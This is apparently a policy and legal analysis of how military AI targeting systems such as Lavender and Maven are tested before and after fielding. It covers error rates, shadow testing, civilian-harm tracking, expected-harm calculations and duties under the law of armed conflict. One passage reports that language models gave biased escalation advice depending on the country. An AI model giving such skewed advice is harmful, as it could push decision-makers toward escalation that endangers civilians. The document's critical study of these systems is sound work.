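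This was a decent measurement. If the sample had 300 people and 30 errors, the true error rate would probably have been between about 7 and 14 per cent. A larger sample would have narrowed that range without changing the decision much, because whoever approved the system already knew it was wrong about roughly one person in ten.

According to Common Dreams' summary of the investigation, Lavender marked 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. This figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list and because it leaves out relatives who were at home when a bomb hit. One source said most of the mistakes came from phones, because a suspect might have given his to a son, a brother or a stranger.

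People were supposed to catch such mistakes, but one source told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). Checking the target's sex could not have revealed that a phone had passed from a militant to his brother. Testing the officers and the software together would have measured how many errors the officers missed.

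The Israeli military disputes this account. According to the AI Incident Database, it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says its rules require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of targets. In a statement to The Guardian, it also denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Outsiders cannot settle the matter. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that they would need full access to the systems to judge the reported claims.

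If Abraham's sources are right, more testing alone would not have protected the people whom Lavender wrongly marked. The army would have needed a limit set in advance and someone with authority to refuse approval if the software failed to meet it. The sample could have satisfied a rule that only requires an army to establish how a system behaves.

### Testing without exposing anyone

Staff could check several hundred of Lavender's targets without attacking any of them. An army can learn a great deal before fielding a system through simulation, exercises and what Davidovic and Regan call shadow testing, which means running the system without acting on its output.

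Simulation is best for testing many combinations of conditions cheaply. Engineers can change the light, angle and camouflage thousands of times and see which changes make the software fail. They can test planning software in a similar way. Callahan reports that his company and CSIS gave language models crisis scenarios written by experts, and found that the models recommended escalation more readily to the United States and Britain than to China, Russia or India. However, Helmer and colleagues say that nobody yet has a validated way to simulate people working with AI.

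To learn how well operators catch the software's errors, an army needs exercises with real operators. It can jam their radios, keep them up all night and plant errors in the software's output. Suppose it hides 50 civilian targets in a list and gives each analyst 20 seconds per target. If the analysts approve 40 of the 50, the army has learned, without harming anyone, that their review is close to worthless. It can then repeat the exercise with two minutes per target, or require analysts to look at the original intelligence before they see the software's answer.

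Silent running gives the most representative sample of the conditions an army faces now. For several weeks, the truck-finding software could process the same video that human analysts watch, without showing them its answers. If the video contains 500 different civilian vehicles a day, the software will have processed more than 2,995 within six days, although the tester must avoid counting the same vehicle on more than one day. The analysts' answers cannot serve as the truth, because the Army's Maven evaluations showed that people misidentify objects too. A second team should therefore investigate the cases where the software and the analysts disagree, and check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

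The same arrangement would make frequent updates much less dangerous. A new model could run silently while the old one stayed in use, and replace it only after doing at least as well on the same video. This would work less well for an agent, which requests information from other systems and acts on the replies. To run an agent silently, testers would have to block its actions, so it would not receive the replies it would get in real use.

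Silent running also cannot show how analysts would react to the software's advice, because they never see it. An army can study their reactions separately by replaying old missions and asking analysts to make mock decisions. But a replay cannot show how an enemy would respond to losing ten trucks to a new drone.

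## How fast errors are noticed in combat, and when learning in use does less harm

The general can find out how an enemy responds to her truck-hunting drone only by using it, but she won't automatically learn about its mistakes. Suppose the drone destroys a tractor at dusk. Somebody has to discover that the wreck was a tractor. Somebody then has to establish that the software marked it, because a soldier may have typed the wrong coordinates or jamming may have pushed the drone off course. The finding also has to reach the engineers, or at least an officer who can ground the drone. If her army completes each of these three steps half the time, the engineers hear of one mistaken strike in eight.

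In combat, operators can easily see whether a drone hit a vehicle, but they seldom learn whether the driver was a civilian, since a farmer and a militiaman in work clothes look alike from the air. With decision-support software, it is also hard to tell whether a mistake came from the software or the officer using it. The officer reads the software's proposal, looks at other intelligence and approves the target. If the file records only the approval, a software error will look like the officer's error.

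### What the US military noticed in Iraq and Syria

The best evidence on how well an army notices its mistakes comes from a campaign planned by people. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) analysed more than 1,300 US military assessments of claims that air strikes had harmed civilians in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan, a journalist, had sued the Pentagon to get the assessments. The military judged just over 200 of the claims credible, meaning that a civilian casualty was more likely than not, and rejected about 1,100.

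Hathaway, a law professor, and Khan read the credible cases with a team of assistants and looked for recurring causes. They compared the files with information from Airwars, a British group that records reports of civilian harm, and with on-the-ground reporting for The New York Times. That reporting covered the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. The files show how a rich, well-equipped military finds out about errors of any kind, but not how often AI errs.

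The files and the ground reporting gave different pictures:

| | Credible cases in the military's files | Cases at the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers took civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% |
| Attackers failed to detect civilians | about 20% | 37% |
| The strike killed or injured children | 27% | 62% |

The sites may not have been typical, so the gaps are only a rough guide to what the military missed. But the military was clearly best at noticing what its cameras filmed. More than half of the credible cases involved somebody who entered the camera's view after a weapon was launched and before it hit, although these cases made up only a tenth of the casualties the military acknowledged. Misidentification, the error that matters most for a drone that looks for trucks, was much rarer in the files than on the ground.

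The military relied almost entirely on video, which often lasted only seconds or minutes. It had filmed the strikes to check whether it had hit the enemy, and the video could not show people under a roof or behind smoke. Across all the files, officials visited only one strike site and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only one other case. A senior official told Khan that "inside the military, you would almost never know" about such errors.

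Records of the strikes were unreliable too. When the military judged a claim non-credible, more than half the time it was because it could find no strike in the area. But its coordinates for one strike were on the wrong side of Mosul, more than eight kilometres from the target. Its coordinates for another strike, just north of Raqqa, were over 100 kilometres from the city. Engineers who used such a log to match a model's outputs with reports of harm would be checking the wrong places.

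Even a well-documented mistake could take years to establish. In April 2015, bombs hit an electricity substation in Mosul and killed at least 18 civilians. The military rejected the claim in October 2016, partly because a witness disagreed with its records about the timing of the third bomb. It accepted the claim in 2018, after Khan visited the site and published her findings. If the Pentagon replaces a frontier model within 30 days of each new release, the model in use at the time of a strike would be replaced long before the military acknowledged such a mistake.

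Crews sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from what they saw. A special operations force looking for an explosives factory near Raqqa saw white bags in a compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. It struck a truck that had left the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions, which seemed to confirm the suspicion and led to approval for strikes on three buildings. Reviewers later found that there had been no secondary explosions and that the supposed factory was more likely a cotton gin. A model trained on that day's video with the crew's labels would have learned to associate white bags with explosives.

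The military drew few lessons even from the harm it acknowledged. Just under 12 per cent of the credible cases led to a full investigation, and only a quarter included any further review, recommendation or lesson learned. The reviewers of the cotton gin strike advised against a full investigation because they expected to learn nothing new from it.

### Tracking civilian harm after the cuts

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to improve civilian harm tracking, the systematic recording and investigation of harm to civilians. The plan called for hiring specialists, setting common procedures and building a database for all commands. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had made progress by February 2025, despite slow hiring and poor oversight from its steering committee. The database was due to enter use in October 2025.

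That February, two senior officials proposed abolishing the programme's main centre or cutting it drastically. Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army had stopped paying for the database, the steering committee had stopped meeting and many of the specialists had left. The inspector general warned that the department might not comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. The under secretary for policy saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and the Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal duties.

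According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which draws on an unreleased Pentagon report, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, cut its own team from ten people to one. When Airwars tried to report civilian deaths from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, it learned that the responsible command had no way to handle such reports. This loss is serious because Airwars reports had prompted most of the assessments that Hathaway and Khan read.

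The centre has developed an AI assistant that helps staff analyse where civilians are. In one Army exercise, it reportedly cut assessment time by 97 per cent. That could be very useful before an attack, but it doesn't show that the assessments are accurate, and the military would still have to find out afterwards whether the attack killed civilians.

The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting its attacks on boats (CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026)). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in the spring 2025 air campaign in Yemen alone. Some of those reports may be wrong, but a department with so few investigators will struggle to show which ones.

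### Thirty mistakes for three reports

Suppose an army recognises a share *d* of its mistaken strikes, traces them to the system and reports them to somebody who can act, and that this person needs *k* reports to see a pattern. On average the army makes 1/*d* mistaken strikes for every report, so it can expect to have made *k*/*d* by the time it notices the fault. If *d* is 10 per cent and *k* is three, that is 3/0.1, or 30 mistaken strikes.

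The error rate does not appear in this formula. A system that errs in 15 per cent of attacks makes 30 mistakes in about 200 attacks, while one that errs in 3 per cent takes about 1,000 attacks to make as many. The better system does less harm per attack, but it produces reports more slowly, so the army has made the same number of mistakes by the time it finds the fault.

Thirty mistakes is only an average. If each mistake has the same independent chance of being reported, there is about a one-in-nine chance that the army will make more than 50 before the third report. If the software has five unrelated faults, engineers need three reports of each. Even if they repair each fault as soon as its pattern is clear, the army can expect about 150 mistakes in all.

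Nobody knows the true value of *d* for any AI system in combat, and it surely depends on the mistake. An army will hear about a bombed school within hours, but may never hear about a farmer killed alone in a field. If it recognises half its mistakes, it can expect six before it sees the pattern, or 300 if it recognises only one in 100. It can instead act on the first report, which cuts the expected number to 1/*d*. But even a good system makes some mistakes, so an officer who suspends a system after every report may go back to an older method that makes more.

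### Testing first or judging in use

A second calculation uses invented numbers to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from using a bad system. An army makes 1,000 attacks a month for a year, and its old method produces errors in 5 per cent of them. A new AI system has a 70 per cent chance of being good, with errors in 3 per cent of attacks, and a 30 per cent chance of being bad, with errors in 15 per cent. If the system is bad, the army returns to the old method as soon as it finds out.

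If the army first runs a conclusive one-month test, it makes 50 mistaken strikes with the old method during that month. After that it can expect 36 a month, because there is a 70 per cent chance that it is using a good system, with 30 mistakes a month, and a 30 per cent chance that it is still using the old method, with 50. The expected total for the year is 50 + 11 × 36, or 446. If the army fields the system at once, it can expect 66 a month until it learns whether the system is good or bad, because there is a 30 per cent chance that the system is bad and makes 150.

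| What the army does | Expected mistaken strikes in the year |
|---|---|
| Never fields the system | 600 |
| Fields it after a conclusive one-month test | 446 |
| Fields it after a conclusive three-month test | 474 |
| Fields it at once and judges it within one month | 462 |
| Fields it at once and takes six months to judge it | 612 |

A month of testing adds 14 mistaken strikes, the difference between 50 and 36. A month of use without knowing whether the system is good adds 30, the difference between 66 and 36. Learning in use therefore does less harm only if testing takes more than about 2.1 times as long as judging the system in combat. Judging it within a month does less harm than a three-month test, but if judging takes six months, the army would have done better never to field the system.

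The time needed to judge a system depends mainly on what share of its mistakes the army recognises. If the army recognises 10 per cent, a good system produces about three reports a month and a bad one about 15, so an officer who drops any system with eight or more reports in a month will rarely be wrong. If the army recognises only 1 per cent, a bad system produces one or two reports in an average month, and there is about a 22 per cent chance that it produces none in the first month. Even after six months, the officer would misjudge the system about one time in twenty.

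A tester knows the right answer for every vehicle, so she recognises every mistake. If her trials are representative, she learns about as much from 100 of them as an army that recognises one mistake in ten would learn from 1,000 attacks. She can often run those 100 trials in much less time than the army would spend waiting for reports, especially if the software runs silently on live video.

The result also depends heavily on the chance that the system is bad. If that chance is only 10 per cent, a month of testing adds 18 mistaken strikes and a month of use before the system is judged adds ten, so fielding at once does less harm even if testing and judging take equally long. This supports early fielding only if an army has good grounds for the 10 per cent estimate, which would usually come from earlier tests.

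Suppose the army in the same example tries limited fielding instead, using the new system for only 100 of its 1,000 attacks in the first month and having investigators check all 100. It can expect about 52 mistaken strikes that month, and those checks will nearly always show whether the system is good. The total for the year is about 448 mistaken strikes, almost the same as with a one-month test. This works only if the army can check those attacks, which may be impossible behind enemy lines.

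The calculation assumes that tests are conclusive, which they seldom are, and leaves out enemies who change their camouflage after the test. Both simplifications make testing first look better than it is. The calculation also assumes that the army drops a bad system, when engineers might repair it. It counts a strike that kills one person the same as a strike that kills 100, and it leaves out soldiers who die because a better weapon came late.

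It also assumes that the number of attacks stays constant, although armies often want AI so that they can attack more. If the good system lets the army make 2,000 attacks a month, its 3 per cent error rate produces 60 mistaken strikes, ten more than the old method did. And it assumes that the army is already fighting. In peacetime the old method makes no mistaken strikes, so waiting for the tests adds none. Ukraine therefore has a much better case for skipping a slow test than a country that expects a war in five years.

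### The 2026 Iran campaign

US forces reportedly used Maven and Claude in the campaign against Iran. According to Human Rights Watch, senior officials credit AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's speed and scale, and Pentagon figures show a surge in use of the system. Some critics blame over-reliance on AI for mistakes and civilian deaths. The Pentagon figures measure how much soldiers used the system, not how often it was wrong, so they cannot settle whether the critics are right.

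The World Health Organization put the death toll in Iran at 3,375 before the ceasefire collapsed in July. The Intercept, which reports the figure, does not say how many of the dead were civilians. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. He knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions", and two months later his command had nothing to add.

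An army cannot estimate an error rate from one investigation. If, for illustration, one munition in 100 hit something that was not a lawful target, there would be about 136 mistaken hits, and a single investigation would cover less than 1 per cent of them. The true number could be much lower or higher.

The investigation that people most want to read concerns the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Intercept reports that a strike there on 28 February, the first day of the campaign, killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and attributes it to the United States. The legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) make the same attribution in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. In November, more than eight months after the strike, they were still relying on the available evidence to assess whether it had broken the law of armed conflict. The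 US military has not officially accepted responsibility, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a news report in The Yeshiva World.

No published inquiry has found that AI selected the school or made the strike more likely. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) treats the strike as an intelligence failure, which could have happened with or without AI. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That danger may well be real, but one developer's opinion is not evidence of what happened in Minab. Investigators would have to find out who or what first proposed the site, how old the information was, what the software displayed and what the officer checked before approving it.

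The Civilian Protection Center could have helped with that work, but officials told The Intercept that the center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Better verification could prevent another such strike, whatever caused the first. But the command will need to test this use of AI too, to learn how often it misses an error or clears a target that an officer would otherwise have questioned.

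The Minab strike is also a poor guide to how quickly the military would notice an ordinary mistake. It killed so many children that journalists and lawyers around the world took an interest. If a drone kills two people in a van outside a small town, one officer with no database may be the only person whose job is to ask who they were.

### Does data from one war help in another?

Some of what an army learns in one war carries over well to the next. A tank has much the same shape in Ukraine as in Iran, and a radio that fails under one kind of jamming will probably fail under the same kind elsewhere. This is one reason British companies want to train AI on Ukraine's combat footage. Human Rights Watch's warning about data from other conflicts applies mainly to a tank's surroundings, such as the people, farm vehicles and soil.

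A model may also identify objects by their surface texture instead of their shape. Kwik cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat. People still saw a cat, but the classifiers labeled it an elephant. A model that identifies trucks by the mud on them may fail in a desert.

A model can also have the same error rates in two places and be far more dangerous in one of them. Suppose the truck-finder marks 95 per cent of military trucks and wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. Near a front that most civilians have left, it scans 1,000 military trucks and 100 civilian vehicles. It marks 950 trucks and one civilian vehicle, so about one in 950 of the vehicles it marks is civilian. In a port city, it scans 100 military trucks and 5,000 civilian vehicles. It marks 95 trucks and 50 civilian vehicles, so about a third of the vehicles it marks are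 civilian. A commander who judged it by its record at the front would badly underestimate the danger to civilians in the city.

The same scene can also mean different things in different wars. In an abandoned village, an empty street suggests that nobody is home. During the battle for Mosul, Iraqi and coalition forces had told residents to shelter indoors, so families could be inside the houses on an empty street. Hathaway and Khan think this helps explain why quick aerial scans missed civilians. A model trained on footage of abandoned villages might make the same mistake.

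Local knowledge can catch such errors if people listen to it. In March 2016, planners saw ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site in Mosul and decided that they were only passing through. One participant objected that, given local customs about where children may play, they probably lived in or near the compound. The strike went ahead, and the military later accepted that it had killed ten children. The New York Times found that 21 members of one family had died. A model could not have learned these customs from footage of the war in Ukraine, however much it was trained on.

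Before relying on a borrowed model, an army can run it over the new region without acting on its output and have people who know the place check what it marks. If the model gets several of the first few hundred civilian vehicles wrong, its record from the last war is of little use.

Records of past mistakes may apply to new places and enemies better than pictures of past targets do. Analysts made almost the same error in Mosul in 2015 and in Kabul in 2021, against different enemies. In Mosul, they treated men opening and closing a gate for arriving cars as a sign that Islamic State controlled a house, and the strike killed four civilians. In Kabul, they were watching an aid worker and took the opening and shutting of a gate behind his car as part of an attack plot. That strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

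A tester could turn the Mosul strike into a standard test. She would show software, or the officers who use it, images of ordinary families in many countries opening gates, and count how often the software or officers report a threat. To build the test, she would need a record of what the analysts saw, what they concluded and what was really there. The Pentagon's cancelled database was meant to store civilian harm reports in a standard form. The Civilian Protection Center produced a classified study of lessons from the 2025 campaign in Yemen, but a defence official told The Intercept that the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes.

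## What the law of armed conflict requires before and after fielding

Under the law of armed conflict, someone has to determine whether using an AI weapon would be lawful before an army adopts it, and every commander who later attacks with it has to take precautions to spare civilians. Neither rule mentions trials or error rates, so lawyers have to work out how much testing the rules imply.

### The duty to review a new weapon

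Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires a legal review of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". If the law would forbid every use, the army may not field the weapon. If it would forbid only some uses, the reviewer has to attach conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines a robot vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on stable ground, but much less well at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist that limits its use to the conditions in which it performed well.

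More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine, but the United States and Israel have not. Many members appear to ignore Article 36, since fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. Most of those countries keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can seldom tell how thorough the reviews are.

States outside the protocol would still have a duty to review their weapons if that duty were part of customary law, which binds every state and develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it. Buchan considers the evidence for a customary duty weak. Few states remain outside the protocol, so there is little practice to show what states would do without it. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law.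 Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them compulsory.

Buchan thinks a narrower duty to check weapons binds all states anyway. They must "respect and ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, and he argues that a state cannot do so if it sends its army a weapon nobody has checked. This duty begins before fielding and covers only the law of armed conflict, while Article 36 applies as soon as a state studies a weapon and requires reviewers to consider human rights and environmental law as well. Kwik sees growing agreement on such a basic duty. If they are right, the Pentagon could change its own directive on autonomous weapons but could not lawfully stop checking new weapons altogether.

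### Software that only recommends

A decision-support system fires nothing, so it may not count as a weapon, but Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare. Buchan adopts a common definition of these as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Under that definition, software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate needs no review, but Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marked people as suspected militants, does, even though people made the final decisions.

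The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, according to Buchan. The Pentagon could therefore field a targeting system like Maven without a weapons review, while Britain might have to review the same software before its officers used it. Kwik assumes for his argument that reviews should cover decision support, but notes that lawyers still disagree.

It may become harder to tell what counts as part of a weapon. In September 2026, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari, uses the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station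 clearly fell outside the old wording. Sari thinks that under the new wording, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of a weapon because it can supply information to one, and might then need an Article 36 review. The group's chair said the change of wording made no real difference.

Sari's reading would make testing more demanding. Suppose one drone films a road, a program at headquarters marks the vehicles, and a second drone attacks. If a different camera feeds the program on another day, engineers who tested it with only the first camera will not have tested that combination.

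### A system already in use

The last stage listed in Article 36 is "adoption", so Kwik offers his open-ended review only as a proposal for what the law should become. He finds even less support for it in customary law.

Buchan also rejects a duty of continuous review, but he thinks a fielded system becomes "new" again after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not require another review, but modifying software that defends an army's own network so that it can attack the enemy's does. He does not discuss retraining, but his test gives a fairly clear answer for the truck-finding software. Engineers could change the colours on its map without a new review, but they would need one if they retrained it to detect trucks under netting, because that changes which vehicles it marks as targets.

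Some states already do more. Australia says it will extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including in service. Under a rule that Kwik quotes, Belgium evaluates a weapon again if relevant information emerges after the first evaluation. Depending on how broadly Belgium reads "relevant information", this could cover an unmodified drone whose hidden fault comes to light in combat.

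Frequent updates may require someone to review a new version overnight. International law lets a commander at the front do this with her legal adviser, but Buchan doubts that they would usually know enough about a complex AI system or be able to reach the engineers who do. An army that wants to retrain its software every week would therefore have to keep qualified reviewers on call.

Trying a prototype at the front does not postpone the first review, because the prototype is still under study or development and Article 36 applies at both stages. A light review may be enough for a drawing or a laboratory model, but it would be odd to apply the same standard to a munition that soldiers are about to fire, since the trial is itself a use in war.

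A state that receives a foreign prototype also has to determine for itself whether the weapon is lawful, rather than simply accept the maker's determination. Ukraine therefore has to review the weapons that companies send to its Test in Ukraine scheme. Buchan would extend the duty to the maker's home state if, for instance, officials there examine the weapon before licensing its export. On his reading, a German prototype could need separate reviews by Germany and Ukraine.

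### Normal expected use

A reviewer judges a weapon by its normal or expected use. She does not have to imagine everything that could go wrong, so she need not reject a rifle because a soldier might shoot a prisoner with it. This standard matters to the dispute because each side can use it to support its position.

Supporters of early fielding can point out, as Kwik does in defending provisional approval, that the law requires only a reasonable judgement at the time of the review. Armies treat other weapons similarly. Kwik notes that a state would not ordinarily reassess a rocket's legality after one freak malfunction in freezing weather.

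Supporters of testing first can reply that expected use includes expected conditions. An army that buys a drone for November expects to use it in snow, under jamming and near farmers on tractors. If engineers have flown it only in summer, the reviewer has little basis for a determination about that use. She could still approve it for summer or for a region without snow, and limited fielding would satisfy the standard in this way.

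The standard creates a problem for sponsors who send a prototype to the front to find out how it fails, because they cannot easily call its failures abnormal. A reviewer should therefore ask what will happen when the prototype fails, as well as whether it works.

Article 36 does not mention testing, and a lawyer can review a new bayonet without trials, but for a learned model she has little evidence besides test results. Buchan expects reviewers to understand how engineers trained a system and what its test results mean, and he puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, reviewers may have to restrict the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, or reject it if those limits are impossible or inadequate.

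He writes that even good test results may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain how a system tells soldiers from civilians. That seems too strict where the tests are large and representative. A system that errs once in 100 trials has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without an error. Luck is a more plausible explanation if the trials happened to leave out whatever fools the system, and understanding how the system works could help testers find such gaps.

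### Attacking with an untested system

A review covers the weapon in general, but each attack must also meet separate rules. Article 51(4) of the protocol forbids indiscriminate attacks, which are those not aimed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, and those using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires.

The Red Cross relies on these bans when it argues that using an unpredictable weapon is like firing blind. A commander cannot aim her drone at army trucks if she does not know what will trigger it, and she cannot limit its effects if she does not know where or when it will stop.

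One reply is that two of the three bans concern what a weapon can do, not what its user knows, and an untested drone may work very well. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia started from the weapon's properties in the case of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired rockets at Zagreb in 1995. In 2007, the judges found that the rocket scattered too widely near its maximum range to hit a specific target. They had evidence about how the rocket behaved. A prosecutor might have no such evidence about an untested drone, and that lack would not prove that the drone is indiscriminate.

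The rule on aiming depends much more on the attacker's knowledge. Buchan compares two soldiers who fire into dense woodland, and who may use the same rifle and hit the same person. The first hears rustling in the trees and fires blindly, which is probably an indiscriminate attack. The second hears movement while crossing enemy territory, after intelligence reports that the enemy plans to attack from that wood, and her fire is probably lawful. Tests give the drone's commander grounds for believing that she is attacking an enemy, roughly as the intelligence reports do for the second soldier.

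The second soldier is still not certain, but the law does not require certainty. Under the Rendulic Rule, lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available to her when she decided. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. He was wrong, but American judges at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge arising from the destruction because, given what he knew, he could honestly have thought it necessary. Likewise, a commander who sends out a well-tested drone does not break the law merely because it fails through a fault that nobody had found.

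The principle gives less leeway to someone who chose not to find out. Kwik writes that reasonable commanders take active steps to reduce uncertainty, and that many commentators regard fielding a black box without trying to understand it as a clear violation. Their view is persuasive for a drone that picks its own targets in a town, but less so for software that suggests places to look, if analysts then confirm every target from other intelligence. That intelligence gives them good grounds for the attack even if the software was poor.

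Courts have not set an error rate that settles the cases in between. In 2011, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina partly because shells had landed more than 200 metres from military targets. The appeal judges overturned the conviction the next year. They found that the trial judges had not explained how they chose the 200-metre limit, and they did not replace it with another. A prosecutor who told a court that a drone may mark no more than one tractor in 1,000 would also have to explain where that figure came from.

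### What is feasible

Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target and take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. They must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a week's delay that is feasible on a quiet front may be impossible during a retreat.

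The duty to take precautions falls on planners and commanders at the time of an attack. This helps the general who skipped the winter trials, because she made that choice months earlier and planned no particular strike. The commander who receives the drone in November can no longer run the trials. She can only ask what engineers have tested, send a second drone to look, wait for daylight or use another weapon. The law controls the general's choice mainly through the review. If that review was careless or never took place, the commander's precautions have to make up for the missing evidence.

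The duty to take "feasible precautions" only partly supports early fielding. A commander does not have to take precautions that are impossible for her, but if she can feasibly use a tested weapon that would gain the same military advantage with less risk to civilians, the law requires her to choose it over an untested drone. If the only alternative is unguided artillery, the drone may be the more careful choice. The legal case for early fielding is strongest when its supporters can show how much harm the older weapon does.

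A commander may also have to decide how to act on a known error rate. The protocol requires her to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. When Britain joined, it declared that it understood this to mean substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the available information. Neither the rule nor Britain's reading of it gives a percentage. But if a sample has shown that software is wrong about one person in ten, as reportedly happened with Lavender, its mark alone leaves obvious doubt about each person on the list, and somebody must resolve that doubt with other evidence before an attack.

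### After the first known failure

The law may excuse a mistake the first time but not when it is repeated. Suppose a drone passes its tests, a reviewer approves it and a soldier confirms each target, but in its first week it hits a tractor with a full trailer at dusk. If the crew followed the rules and had no reason to expect this, the strike was probably an honest error.

The report then reaches every unit. In the second week, another commander wants to fly at dusk, again with one soldier confirming each target. Because that precaution has just failed in the same conditions, she now has to consider others, such as adding a second camera from another angle or waiting until morning. These may not be feasible if enemy trucks are about to fire on her troops, but she needs a reason for leaving them out. An officer who has changed nothing after ten tractors have been hit can hardly call the next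 strike on one an accident.

Kwik bases this duty on precautions the law already requires, so it does not depend on his proposal for open-ended reviews. He argues that once officers know of a risk, they would act unreasonably if they kept using the system as before. Under US military guidance, units should learn from civilian casualties and even near misses, and the Pentagon's law of war manual covers assessments after an attack under the heading of feasible precautions.

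If engineers send a commander a new version and say that it recognises trailers, she should ask how they tested the repair. Unless they can tell her, the earlier strikes still give her reason to expect another. A log of the system's decisions is legally important because it can show what went wrong and how soon somebody could have known. Logging every mistake makes it harder for an army's officers to claim they were surprised, so some armies may be tempted to keep poor logs.

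### The bans on human experiments

If an army sends an untested weapon into combat to see how it behaves, is it conducting an unlawful experiment on the people there? Several treaties forbid medical or scientific experiments on human beings. They do so in different words and protect different people:

| Treaty rule | Whom it protects |
|---|---|
| Third Geneva Convention, Article 13 | Prisoners of war |
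| Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 32 | Civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupying power |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 11 | People in the power of the opposing side, or whom a party has detained because of the conflict |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 7 | Anyone under the state's jurisdiction who has not freely consented |

Testing a weapon on a prisoner is plainly unlawful. In September 1944, SS doctors at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp had prisoners shot with poisoned bullets and recorded how they died. American judges at Nuremberg later convicted one of the doctors present, Joachim Mrugowsky. Under Article 11 of Additional Protocol I, such a test would be unlawful even if the prisoner consented.

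The Geneva rules on experiments do not yet protect an enemy soldier driving a truck behind his own lines, because he is not in his attacker's power. The attacker may lawfully try to kill him. The rules start to protect him when he surrenders or falls into the attacker's power. A farmer on the enemy's side of the front is not in the attacker's power either, but other rules protect him from attack, chiefly those on distinction and precautions.

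The argument from Article 32 is stronger in occupied territory. Lawyers read "in the hands of" broadly enough to include people who live under an occupying army, even if no soldier has detained them. If that army released an untested drone over a village to see whom it would attack, the villagers would be among the people Article 32 protects, but a court would still have to decide that the flight was a scientific experiment on them. The article's exception for medical treatment fits procedures on a patient or prisoner much better than an air attack.

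The covenant's ban is broader because its words "no one" include a state's own people. A Ukrainian farmer on land that Ukraine controls is under Ukraine's jurisdiction, and states may not suspend Article 7 even in an emergency. If a prototype over his field mistakes his tractor for a Russian truck, his lawyer could point out that he never consented and argue that soldiers were collecting data on how the prototype behaved around people like him. The state would answer that the soldiers were attacking Russian trucks, that he was never the subject of a study and that the ban was a response to the experiments in Nazi camps.

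The state would probably win, because no established ruling applies any of these bans to the use of a new weapon against an enemy, or to bystanders hit by mistake. States have always learned about weapons by using them. If the bans covered such use, the first shot from a new rifle at an enemy soldier could be an unlawful experiment, even though the same shot from an old rifle would be an ordinary act of war. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held, on a related question, that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in hostilities violates the covenant's right to life. A court might well treat the ban on experiments in the same way.

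A weapon trial could still violate the ban on experiments, for example if officers held fire on a military target and sent the drone over a market to see whether it would attack shoppers. They could not justify this as an attack on an enemy. But it would be an unlawful attack under ordinary rules, so a prosecutor would hardly need the ban. Whether people near the front can complain that an army is using them as test subjects is mainly a moral question that depends on consent.

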